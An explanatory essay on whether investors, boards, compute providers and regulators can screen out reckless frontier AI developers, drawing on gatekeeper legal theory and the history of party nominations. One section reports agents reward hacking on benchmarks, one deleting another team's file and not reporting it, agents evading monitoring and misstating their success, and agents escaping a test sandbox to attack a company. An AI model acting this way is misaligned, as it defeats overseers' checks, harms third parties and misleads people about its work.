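# Relying on Institutional Gatekeepers to Screen Out Reckless Frontier AI Developers

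## What would it mean to screen out a reckless AI developer?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They all need a great deal of money and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. They also answer to a board of directors and to the laws of the countries where they operate. Many plans for governing advanced AI rely on this dependence. Their designers assume, often without saying so, that a developer careless enough to be dangerous would eventually need help from someone who would refuse to give it.

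A gatekeeper is an institution that can withhold approval or support that an actor needs. Four kinds matter for AI. Investors can withhold money. Boards can reject management's plans and dismiss the chief executive. Compute providers, mainly cloud companies and data-centre owners, can refuse access to computing hardware. Regulators can refuse permission to train or release a model, if a legislature has given them that power. Political parties were once similar gatekeepers for people who wanted to run for office, but they have lost much of that power.

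A reckless developer is one that builds or releases models while disregarding serious risks that it knows or should know about. A gatekeeper makes a wrongful pass when it lets through a developer or model that it should have stopped, and a wrongful refusal when it stops one that it should have let through. Any gatekeeper can avoid wrongful passes by refusing everyone, so a low count of one error shows little about how well it screens unless the other count is also known.

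### The legal theory of gatekeepers

Lawyers have studied this arrangement for decades, mostly in connection with corporate fraud. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should penalise people who neither committed a wrong nor were its main beneficiaries, but might have prevented it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used "gatekeeper liability" to mean penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

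Suppose a company wants to sell shares using false accounts and needs an accountant's signature. The accountant faces a legal penalty if the fraud comes out, so he refuses to sign, and the sale does not go ahead. The threat of a penalty might not have deterred the company's own managers, because they stood to gain so much. In *Beyond Liability*, Cunningham (2007) quotes an earlier article in which Kraakman reasons that outsiders "are likely to have less to gain and more to lose" than managers do.

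Gatekeepers differ from whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to the authorities or the public. A gatekeeper only has to stop helping, and can do so without telling anyone. According to Cunningham, a professional who cannot get a client to correct a false statement may simply resign. But some, such as an auditor whose client refuses to correct an illegal act, must both resign and disclose the act. The difference matters for AI because a cloud company that quietly turns a developer away achieves little if the next cloud company never learns why.

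Kraakman was writing about liability, but plans for AI often rely on gatekeepers to refuse support without penalizing those who don't. An investor who faces no legal penalty for funding a reckless developer has only conscience, reputation and fear of losing money as reasons to say no. It is not clear that adding a penalty would be an improvement. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) presents the objection that such liability is justified only where, combined with direct liability for wrongdoers, it deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. Kraakman's theory covered only private parties, but regulators belong on the list because they too work by withholding something.

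Cunningham, restating the theory that Kraakman pioneered, sets out the conditions for gatekeeping to work. The actor must have to pass through the gate, with no other way in, and the gate must stay shut unless the gatekeeper chooses to open it. The gatekeeper needs enough influence over the applicant to make it change its behavior. It also needs independence and a reputation worth more to it than any bribe. Legal theorists expect gatekeepers to be independent most easily when they have many applicants, so that no single fee matters much. That condition fits AI poorly, because there are few frontier developers and any one of them may be a very large customer.

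In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook in 2012 to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse certification, and Facebook could respond by taking its business elsewhere. Van Loo contrasts this with large companies that police their suppliers and partners, and can end the relationship, which may be devastating for the other side. A cloud company with scarce chips might have similar power over an AI developer, but it would be more like Facebook's auditor if it depended on that developer for much of its income.

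Gilson (1990) put the matter as a set of questions about lawyers, whom he considered as a check on lawsuits brought for strategic advantage. Could they detect such suits? Would they want to be gatekeepers? Would their clients allow it? Together with the conditions above, these give four tests for any AI gatekeeper:

- Can the developer bypass it? A bypass is a way to get what the gatekeeper controls without its approval, for instance from a rival supplier or in another country.
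- Can it see the danger? A gatekeeper that learns of a risk only after a model's release has nothing left to withhold.
- Does it want to refuse? Refusal may cost it fees, profits or political favour.
- Does it have the power to refuse? It needs the legal right to say no, and it needs the refusal to stick when others push back.

Good answers to three of these questions do not make up for a bad answer to the fourth. It is still unclear whether US regulators pass the power test. Three bills before Congress in early December 2026, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none of them is law.

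Screening also depends on how the gates are arranged. Investors, boards, compute providers and regulators stand roughly in series, meaning that a developer must get past all of them. Gates of the same kind often stand in parallel, so a developer needs to get past only one. Suppose ten investors consider a reckless developer, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose the same developer must pass four gates in series, and each independently has a 50% chance of wrongly letting it through. The chance that it passes all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

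The 6% figure assumes that the gatekeepers fail independently. A shared cause, such as an investment boom that enriches shareholders, directors and cloud companies at once, can make several fail together and push the figure back up towards 50%. Requiring approval from all four gatekeepers also blocks some careful developers. If each gatekeeper wrongly refuses a careful developer one time in ten, that developer gets through only about 66% of the time.

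### Screening the developer or screening its conduct

A gatekeeper can screen developers, by deciding who may reach the frontier, or screen their conduct, by deciding which models they may train or release. An investor who declines to fund a new laboratory because of the people running it is screening the developer. Screening conduct leaves the company in business whatever the decision.

The US government screened conduct in the summer of 2026. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time for assessments of what the model could do, and then released it to the public on July 9. Officials needed to know about one model's abilities and did not have to decide whether OpenAI was a careless company. One of the three bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act, would turn this into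 a licensing regime by requiring approval before any advanced model is released.

A developer's conduct is easier to judge than the developer itself, because there is something concrete to examine. But each model needs a new judgement, and a check at release comes after training, when a careless company may already be using the model internally. Screening the developer happens earlier and could prevent both the training and the internal use. But it requires predicting how people will behave, often with little evidence, and a wrongful refusal can put a company out of business.

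### Why recklessness is hard to measure

Recklessness is about how a company treats a risk, but outsiders mostly see the results. Luck can keep a careless developer out of trouble for years, and a careful developer's model can still misbehave in a way nobody foresaw. Judging what a developer "should know" also requires a standard for what a competent developer would have tested for.

Companies' own promises are a poor substitute for such a standard. The best-known attempt to grade whole companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, whose newest edition is from July 2026. Its reviewers concluded that the reassuring public messages of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation, which made their stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. The reviewers also found that published safety frameworks sometimes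 lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and any clear statement of who decides.

The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public material and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems, the highest grade was a D+.

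Parts of this assessment come close to measuring recklessness. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about deployment, which suggests that the company could learn of a serious risk and carry on. But the Future of Life Institute counts ten of its 37 indicators as concerning information sharing, so a secretive company loses marks even if it is careful.

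Broken promises are also a poor test for screening companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they came near certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. An investor who refused every company that had retreated from such a pledge would refuse the four with the best grades.

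### Testing models instead of companies

The alternative is to test what the models do. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It publicly records how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) finds a shortcut that satisfies the scorer without doing the job properly, or breaks a limit it should respect. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

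In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table lists some of these rates beside the company grades.

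| Developer | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | Gray Swan cheating rates, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

Cheating rates can vary widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and more often than the model from xAI, a company with a failing grade. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. A regulator screening conduct can treat each model separately, but an investor has to judge Google as a whole, and would reach a very different verdict depending on which model it looked at.

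The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Small gaps between models next to each other in the ranking mean little because the margins of error are large. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

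Cheating rates also depend on the wording of the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against cheating became stricter, although four of the models cheated more under stricter wording. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found, in experiments with 20,111 agents, that agents that rarely cheat alone mostly cheat after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% followed. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent behaves in a team.

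Evaluators are cautious about such numbers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its cheating rates as lower bounds because the institute's automated monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST warned that its figures show what its current tool detects and are not an absolute claim about any model. Records of real use avoid some of the artificiality of tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions.

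Even a perfect measure of a model's behaviour would not show whether its developer was careful. OpenAI has the best score in Gray Swan's cheating test, yet in July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents escaped a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Neither the December score nor the escape by itself shows whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions in July. Judging that would require knowing what its staff expected, which warnings they had and who decided to go ahead. Directors can demand such records, but an investor or a cloud company often has to rely on what the developer chooses to show.

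## How did political parties screen candidates, and how did they lose the power to?

For most of American history, nobody could become a major party's candidate for president without the support of its leaders. From the 1830s until 1968, the parties chose their candidates at national conventions, where party leaders controlled most of the delegates. Ordinary voters had little influence until the general election.

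### How a convention chose a candidate

State and local party committees picked the delegates, who generally voted as their state's leaders told them to. A politician who wanted the nomination therefore had to win over governors, senators and big-city mayors, many of whom had government jobs and other favours to trade. At the convention the delegates voted in rounds until one candidate had enough votes. If the voting stalled, the leaders bargained between rounds and moved their delegates to someone they could all accept.

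In 1920, a group of Republican senators and party leaders met at night in a Chicago hotel suite to break a deadlock over the party's presidential nomination (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018, *How Democracies Die*). A candidate needed 493 delegates. General Leonard Wood led with 287, and Senator Warren Harding of Ohio was a distant fourth with 65½. The group went through the candidates' weaknesses, settled on Harding and told him soon after two in the morning. By the next evening he had 692½ delegates, although he had won only about 4% of the vote in that year's primaries.

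Primaries are elections in which a party's voters choose among its candidates. Two dozen states held them in 1916, but their delegates could still support anyone at the convention, so party leaders treated the results mainly as evidence of popularity. John F. Kennedy, a Catholic, won the 1960 primary in overwhelmingly Protestant West Virginia. Albert and La Raja write in *Feeble Gatekeepers* that this appeared to show party leaders he could be elected despite his religion.

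Party leaders did well on all four tests of a gatekeeper. They could recognize dangerous candidates because they had worked with most of the candidates for years and knew how they behaved under pressure. They could refuse a candidate because they controlled the delegates. They also wanted to refuse extremists, though Levitsky and Ziblatt attribute this more to caution than to principle, since the leaders wanted safe candidates who could win. Candidates could bypass the leaders only by running outside the two main parties, which was close to hopeless.

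The carmaker Henry Ford had far more support among the public than among party leaders. He published articles claiming that Jewish bankers were conspiring against America, and he was a folk hero in much of the rural Midwest. In the summer of 1923, *Collier's* magazine polled more than 250,000 of its readers about the next presidential election, and Ford came first, well ahead of President Harding. It then polled 116 leaders of the two parties. Ford came a distant fifth among them, and he never ran.

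George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, won 43% of the vote in Maryland's Democratic primary in 1964, and by 1968 about 40% of Americans approved of him. But he knew Democratic leaders would never nominate him, so he ran that year as a third-party candidate and got 13.5% of the vote.

Levitsky and Ziblatt conclude that parties did more than the public's commitment to democracy to protect the United States from would-be authoritarians. Their cases only partly support this. The two *Collier's* polls surveyed the magazine's readers, who were not a fair sample of voters, and nobody knows how Ford would have done in a real campaign. Still, the polls are good evidence that party leaders applied a different standard from the public, and that the leaders' standard determined who was nominated.

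The leaders also made wrongful passes, such as Harding, whose presidency was full of scandal. More seriously, Protect Democracy's *How did we get here* (2023) points out that white supremacists dominated the Democratic Party in the South from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, until the middle of the twentieth century, and ran authoritarian one-party states there. The party's national leaders could turn away a lone extremist without losing much support, but they could not turn away a faction whose votes they needed to win elections. Women, minorities and the poor had almost no say in these decisions, and there is no count of the good candidates who never got a hearing.

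### How the parties gave up control of the delegates

The system broke down in 1968, when the Vietnam War split the Democrats. Senators Eugene McCarthy and Robert Kennedy both opposed the war and ran against each other in the primaries until Kennedy was assassinated in June. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey, whom voters associated with the war, entered no primaries but won the nomination on the first ballot because the party's leaders supported him. Outside the convention in Chicago, police attacked protesters, and television carried the scenes across the country.

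*Political Parties in Rough Weather* (Cohen, Karol and colleagues, 2008) argues that Democratic Party leaders still controlled nominations in 1968 but had lost legitimacy. Humphrey tried to regain it by agreeing to a commission on the nomination rules, which became known as the McGovern–Fraser Commission. In its report, the commission warned that people would turn to "the anti-politics of the street" if they had no real say in nominations.

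The commission wanted states to choose delegates openly and to let more party members take part. It did not tell them to hold primaries, but state officials soon realised that a primary was the simplest way to comply and that an important one might also attract spending by campaigns and television networks (Shor 2023, *We Report, We Decide*). Primaries chose 38% of the Democratic delegates in 1968 and, on Albert and La Raja's figures, 73% by 1976. The Republicans soon made similar changes.

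Candidates now also chose their own delegates in advance for their loyalty, and these delegates had to follow the primary result. This left party leaders who disliked the winner with nobody to bargain with at the convention.

The change quickly affected who won nominations. In 1972 George McGovern, who had chaired the commission, won the Democratic nomination with almost no support from party officials. Four years later the nomination went to Jimmy Carter, a former governor of Georgia whom few people in national politics knew. Averell Harriman, a veteran Democrat, complained that he did not know Carter and that, as far as he knew, "none of my friends know him, either".

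Shortly before the commission began work, the political scientists Nelson Polsby and Aaron Wildavsky warned that primaries could produce extremists and demagogues with no party loyalties to restrain them. Levitsky and Ziblatt quote the warning in The New Republic. In *Consequences of Party Reform* (1983), Polsby explained why the new rules might have this effect. According to the summary of the book in adambrown.info's *Polsby*, primaries make candidates concentrate on mobilising factions instead of building coalitions.

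At the old party conventions, a candidate with a quarter of the delegates had to make deals with other delegates to win the nomination. In a primary with seven candidates, someone with 25% of the vote can come first while the other six split the rest, even if all their voters would rank the winner last. An outsider with devoted followers can therefore beat several candidates whom most of the party would have found acceptable.

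Polsby also thought the news media would take over the parties' role as go-betweens. Voters cannot get to know a dozen candidates personally, as a senator or party chairman might, so they depend on what journalists tell them. He feared this would make nominations subject to "crazes or manias", with candidates cast as heroes or bums.

### The invisible primary

For about twenty years it looked as if Polsby had been too pessimistic. The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, the television preacher Pat Robertson, the commentator Pat Buchanan and the publisher Steve Forbes all ran as outsiders between 1984 and 2000 and lost. In the early 1980s the Democrats took back a little control by giving 15% to 20% of convention votes to "superdelegates", who were mostly elected officials and did not have to follow the primary results. The Republicans had no equivalent, but outsiders lost in their party too.

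*The Party Decides* (2008), by Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller, argues that party leaders had learned to act earlier, in the "invisible primary", the period before voting starts when party figures, donors and the press sort the candidates. The book defines the party broadly, counting interest groups and activists, who work for the same side year after year, along with politicians and officials.

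Such people mattered because no candidate could fight primaries in fifty states without a lot of help. Candidates toured the country asking for it, and insiders discussed who was competent, who could win and who would be acceptable to the party's main groups. Once most insiders had settled on one candidate, that candidate got the endorsements, donors and experienced campaign workers. The other candidates found it hard to continue, and voters tended to follow politicians and groups they trusted.

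The main evidence was a count of endorsements. In *Polls or Pols*, Karol, Noel and colleagues (2003) collected every public endorsement they could find from before the Iowa caucuses, the first contest of the season. They typically found 300 to 400 per race. They weighted each by the endorser's importance, so that a president counted for more than a basketball star, and calculated each candidate's share.

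Between 1980 and 2000, a candidate's share of endorsements had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of delegates the candidate later won (1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation for opinion polls was slightly higher, at 0.93. In a statistical model that included both, ten extra percentage points of endorsements went with about six extra points of delegates among candidates with the same standing in the polls. Money added almost nothing once the model accounted for polls and endorsements.

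In a test of whether endorsements or polls changed first, endorsements influenced later polls about three times as strongly as polls influenced later endorsements. This suggests that insiders were not simply backing whoever was already popular. The 1980 Republican nomination race fits this pattern. Former president Gerald Ford was close behind Ronald Reagan in early polls, but insiders doubted that Ford could win, and he eventually stayed out. John Connally, a former governor of Texas, raised more early money than anyone else but got few endorsements and few votes.

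Cohen and colleagues counted nine contested nominations from 1980 to 2000. In eight of them, insiders united behind one candidate, and that candidate won. In the ninth, the Democratic race of 1988, Michael Dukakis had more endorsements than anyone else but not a majority, and he also won.

But nine races is a small sample, and insiders may have backed candidates for qualities that voters would have liked anyway. The political scientist William Mayer thought that candidates with the most money, the best staff and the strongest polls would win whatever party leaders did. Cohen and colleagues themselves accepted part of the case against party power in the 1970s. Insiders united behind a candidate in two of the three contested races of 1972 and 1976, and only one of those candidates won. Cohen and colleagues blamed this partly on leading candidates who did not yet understand the new rules and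 skipped early contests. By 1980 all the candidates had learned to compete everywhere.

The Monkey Cage's *Why Endorsements Matter in Presidential Nominations* (2007) reported that endorsements were the best predictor of delegates, just as the pattern was weakening. In 2004 Howard Dean, an opponent of the Iraq War who insulted his party's leaders and recruited supporters over the internet, won the Democrats' invisible primary but collapsed in Iowa. In 2008 Hillary Clinton had about half of the Democrats' public endorsements but lost to Barack Obama, who had far fewer when the voting began.

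In early 2008 the authors thought that bad luck might explain some of this, and that cable news, blogs and online video might explain some of the rest. In a 2016 article they gave a fuller explanation, blaming new political media, a flood of early money and conflict between party factions.

New media let candidates reach voters without the party's help and drew attention to the invisible primary, which made it harder for insiders to agree on a candidate quietly. Candidates could also find money outside the party more easily, from small donors online or a single billionaire, and the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling had loosened the limits on outside spending. Albert and La Raja observe that a party can still cut off funds to a candidate it dislikes, but that the candidate can often replace them.

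This is compatible with the earlier finding that money had little effect of its own. Early money can weaken the party without deciding the nomination, by keeping six or seven candidates in the race who would once have had to drop out. This prevents insiders from uniting the party behind one of them. Factional conflict has the same result, because endorsements are a weak signal when factions endorse different candidates.

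### The Republican race of 2016

All three problems existed when Donald Trump announced his candidacy in June 2015. He had never held office, had changed parties several times and faced sixteen opponents. He led the polls by November, but the forecaster Nate Silver put his chance of winning the nomination at well under 20% because party insiders did not support him.

By Levitsky and Ziblatt's count, Jeb Bush had 31 endorsements from Republican governors, senators and House members on the day of the Iowa caucuses, February 1, 2016. Marco Rubio had 27, Ted Cruz had 18, Rand Paul had 11 and Trump had none.

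Those figures show that the party agreed on rejecting Trump but hadn't settled on an alternative. Bush led with only 36% of the endorsements held by the top four. This would have mattered less at an old convention, where delegates could block Trump first and look for a compromise afterwards. In a primary, insiders can stop one candidate only by getting voters to unite behind another. *The Party Decides* never claimed that a divided party could do that, so 2016 is a poor test of whether a united party still could.

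Trump also needed insiders less than earlier outsiders did. By one estimate, he received up to $2 billion worth of free news coverage during the primaries. By another count, the Twitter accounts of four major television networks mentioned him twice as often as they mentioned Hillary Clinton, his opponent in the general election. He was already a celebrity, and he had sympathetic hosts on conservative radio and cable television. This attention probably won him votes as well as reflecting his popularity. Shor studied coverage before the primaries and found evidence that it directly affects a candidate's standing in the polls.

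Trump came second in Iowa with 24% of the vote. Robertson and Buchanan had won about the same share there in 1988 and 1996, Forbes had won more in 2000, and all three had soon faded. But Trump then won New Hampshire and South Carolina. Two members of the House endorsed him, but only after South Carolina. By the end of the primaries he had 46 endorsements from governors and members of Congress, less than a third of Rubio's total, but he had won nearly 14 million votes, about 45% of all those cast.

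Some Republicans still hoped to stop Trump at the convention in July. They urged the party's 112-member rules panel to let delegates vote as they liked, as delegates had before 1972. Levitsky and Ziblatt think this never had a chance. The panel had the formal power to change the rules, but taking the nomination away from the candidate with the most votes would have looked illegitimate to much of the party. Humphrey's nomination in 1968 had caused a similar problem for the Democrats, even though everyone had known the rules in advance.

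Levitsky and Ziblatt regard Trump as the kind of demagogue that parties ought to keep out, and they argue that Republican leaders had one more chance to stop him, by supporting Clinton in the general election, as some French conservatives supported Emmanuel Macron against Marine Le Pen in 2017. Most supported Trump instead. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that such gatekeeping conflicts with a party's duty to represent its own voters, and people who disagree with their view of Trump will think the primaries worked properly.

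Endorsements can still help predict who will win a nomination. In *Forecasting the 2024 Republican Presidential Nomination*, Sebold and Steger used them together with polls and money, and correctly forecast that Trump would win again. But Trump had taken over the party by then, and insiders who endorse their existing leader are not screening candidates, even if their choices match the result.

### The Labour leadership election of 2015

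Members of Parliament in Britain's Labour Party could keep candidates for party leader off the ballot, but in 2015 they let through one whom many of them opposed. Labour MPs had elected the leader on their own until 1980, and then shared the decision with local parties and trade unions. New rules in 2014 gave one equal vote each to MPs, ordinary members, trade unionists who had signed up, and supporters who had paid a small fee. But MPs kept sole control over who could stand, as Dorey and Denham explain in *‘The Longest Suicide Vote in History’*. A candidate needed nominations from 15% of them, which in 2015 meant 35 out of 232.

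Jeremy Corbyn, a veteran left-winger with little support among his fellow MPs, had 18 nominations on the final morning, according to LSE's *Clear factions have emerged in the Parliamentary Labour Party*. He reached 35 two minutes before the deadline, the BBC's *Labour leadership* reported, and ended with 36.

Some of these MPs did not want Corbyn to win. Sadiq Khan, who was running for mayor of London, said openly that he would nominate him but vote for someone else, so that the party could have the widest possible debate. Margaret Beckett, a former foreign secretary, later called herself a "moron" for nominating him. In the BBC's *Margaret Beckett* she said, "At no point did I intend to vote for Jeremy myself". Dorey and Denham estimate that up to 14 of his nominators voted for another candidate. If two of them had refused to nominate him, Corbyn would have missed the ballot.

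| Candidate | Nominations from MPs | Share of the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | 68 | 19.0% |
| Yvette Cooper | 59 | 17.0% |
| Liz Kendall | 41 | 4.5% |
| Jeremy Corbyn | 36 | 59.5% |

Lending Corbyn a nomination had seemed harmless. Hardly anyone thought he could win, and activists were campaigning online for MPs to put him on the ballot, as LabourList's *Labour leadership* (2015) reported. In 2010 another left-winger, Diane Abbott, had also reached the ballot with borrowed support, after starting the last morning with just 11 nominations, and she lost. Each MP could treat the nomination as a gesture towards open debate and leave the voters to reject Corbyn.

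The voters were no longer the ones MPs were used to. Corbyn won 84% of the votes of supporters who had paid the fee, many of whom had joined after he became a candidate. These new voters only partly explain his win. MPs had also misjudged their own party, whose full members gave him 49.6% of their votes, more than twice as many as anyone else.

Whether MPs should have kept Corbyn off the ballot is a political question. Abbott complained at the time that the threshold already shut out newer and younger candidates as well as the left, and excluding Corbyn would have denied most voters in the contest the candidate they wanted. But the MPs who thought he would lead Labour to defeat gave up their veto over his candidacy.

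Labour MPs could not regain the power to screen their leader. In June 2016 they passed a motion of no confidence in Corbyn by 172 votes to 40, but he stayed on as leader (Cowburn, 2016). In the month Corbyn got onto the ballot, Frank Field, an MP who had nominated him, had asked for a rule making it easier to remove a failing leader.

### Removed, bypassed or left open

Screening failed differently in each case. The McGovern–Fraser reforms changed the rules so that Democratic leaders no longer controlled the delegates. The leaders could judge candidates as well as before, and many would have liked to reject McGovern and Carter, but they had lost the power to do so. In 2016 Trump used new channels to bypass Republican insiders. They could still withhold endorsements and organisation, but he won without either. In 2015 Labour MPs still had the power to screen candidates, and nobody had found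 a way around it, but they didn't use it.

One failure can also make another more likely. Free television coverage would have helped Trump much less at a convention like the one in 1920, where Harding won the nomination with hardly any primary votes.

A rule change is the easiest of the three to notice, because it happens publicly on a known date. A bypass can exist for years before a candidate is strong enough to use it, and until then the gatekeeper's record looks excellent. Insiders did not lose a nomination between 1980 and 2000, which is one reason forecasters still trusted them in late 2015. An open gate may give no warning. Labour's gate had become stricter on paper the year before Corbyn stood, when the share of MPs a candidate needed rose from 12.5% to 15%.

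## Did weaker party screening let through worse candidates?

American party leaders lost most of their control over nominations, but that alone does not show that nominees got worse. A nominee can be worse because they hold more extreme views, know less about how to govern, or have less respect for elections and courts. Political scientists have mostly studied extreme views because they can measure them using legislators' votes. Levitsky and Ziblatt were worried mainly about respect for democracy, which is much harder to measure.

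### Primaries and extreme legislators

Many journalists and scholars blame primaries for polarisation, the growing distance between the two parties in Congress. They reason that primary voters are more ideological than other voters, so candidates who need their support move away from the centre. If so, members of Congress should have become more extreme when their states replaced party conventions with primaries.

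Hirano, Snyder and colleagues (2010), in *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress*, tested this on seven states that made primaries compulsory unusually late, from Utah in 1938 to Indiana in 1976. They used recorded votes to place members of Congress on a left–right scale, and measured how much more extreme each was than the average member of the same party. They then checked whether this changed in the seven states after primaries became compulsory. Senators showed no clear change. House members became slightly more moderate, by about 0.08 on a scale from roughly −1 to 1. The House result covers only five states, because Indiana and New York already had primaries for House seats.

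The longer history also does little to support the theory. Protect Democracy points out that Congress was highly polarised in the late nineteenth century, when party leaders and conventions chose most candidates, and unusually united in the 1950s and 1960s, when primaries were widespread. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because so much else changed over that time.

Reformers often propose opening primaries to people outside the party, hoping these voters will choose moderates. *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?*, by McGhee, Masket and colleagues, tested this using the voting records of almost 18,000 state legislators and 22 changes that state parties made to their rules between 1992 and 2010. Most of the differences were small, and several were in the opposite direction from what reformers hoped. The largest moderating effect, among Democrats elected in fully open primaries, was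 less than a quarter of the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican in a typical state.

States might open their primaries because their politicians are already extreme, which would hide any moderating effect of open primaries. McGhee and colleagues therefore also looked at Alaska, California and Washington, which had let voters pick candidates from any party, race by race, until the Supreme Court struck the system down in 2000. The ruling forced all three to adopt stricter rules. The theory predicts that their politicians would then become more extreme, but only California's Democrats did.

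Members of Congress might also vote in a more extreme way because they fear a primary challenge, even if none comes. Fowler and Fu (2026), in *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?*, examined about 8 million votes that members cast between 1995 and 2022. Because states hold their primaries on different dates, mostly between March and September, the researchers could compare members who had just got past their primary with party colleagues who were voting on the same bills but still had theirs ahead. Members voted only slightly more moderately once their primary was over. If they always voted as they did after their primary, the gap between the parties would be about 1% smaller.

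Together these studies make it unlikely that primaries explain much of the polarisation in Congress. They are less informative about gatekeeping. McGhee and colleagues compared one kind of primary with another, so party leaders had no formal veto in most of their cases. Fowler and Fu followed the same politicians before and after a primary, so their study cannot show whether primaries bring different people into politics.

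Hirano and colleagues come closest to testing the loss of a gatekeeper. They found no polarising effect from the introduction of primaries, which could mean that party screening never mattered much, or that it survived the change. Party leaders may have gone on steering nominations informally. According to Protect Democracy, the leaders who accepted primaries in the early twentieth century expected to do this, because voters knew little about the candidates and would need guidance.

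It may have weakened since. The political scientist Mike Cowburn, in *Party Transformation in Congressional Primaries*, finds that most congressional primaries in 2006 were contests over competence and local ties. By 2020 most were ideological contests in which rival factions of the party supported different candidates. Cowburn concludes that this shift added to polarisation, though only under some conditions and not because of what primary voters wanted. Hirano and colleagues' data end in 2006, just as the shift was starting.

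There is less research on whether primaries choose competent people, and the findings are mixed. In an area where one party nearly always wins, its candidate will probably be elected even if she is incompetent, so the primary is the only real chance to reject her. Hirano and Snyder (2014), in *Primary Elections and the Quality of Elected Officials*, found that primaries were especially good at selecting high-quality candidates in these areas when no incumbent was running. Protect Democracy, by contrast, links primaries to a growing number of nominees with little political experience or interest in making laws. Experience is an imperfect measure of quality, though, since Harding was a sitting senator when he was nominated.

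A voting record also shows very little about whether a politician would accept losing an election. A legislator who always voted with the party but had no respect for democracy would look ordinary in all of this research.

### The general election as a second filter

Voters can still reject a bad nominee in the general election. To find out how often they do, researchers compare House primaries that an extremist narrowly won with those that an extremist narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the districts should otherwise be alike, and any difference in the general election should come from the choice of nominee. Comparing all extremist nominees with all moderate ones would be misleading, because parties tend to nominate them in different kinds of districts. The researchers judge how extreme each candidate is by which other politicians the candidate's donors support.

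In the first results from this method, which covered primaries between 1980 and 2010, nominating the extremist lowered the party's vote share by about 8 to 12 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 53 points.

Later work has made the penalty look much smaller. In *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'*, Hall and Thompson (2025) retracted most of what they had concluded from a similar study of elections between 2006 and 2014, after Adam Bonica alerted them to a flaw. The extremists who narrowly won their primaries happened to be running in districts where their party had done about 6 to 12 points worse in the previous presidential election, so they were likely to do badly whatever their views. Most of the effect disappeared once Hall and Thompson allowed for this, and they now write that the finding "should not be relied on". They found no comparable flaw in a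 larger set of elections from 1980 to 2012, where the penalty was about 4 to 5 points.

A penalty of that size works as a filter only where elections are close. A party that would have won 53% of the vote with a moderate drops to 48% with an extremist and loses the seat, while one that would have won 65% still wins with 60%. In the original data, the extremist's chance of winning hardly fell in safe districts, where the party could normally expect at least 60% of the vote for president. By that standard, about half of House districts were safe for one party or the other in 2008. In those districts the general election adds almost no screening, so whoever wins the dominant party's primary will probably take office.

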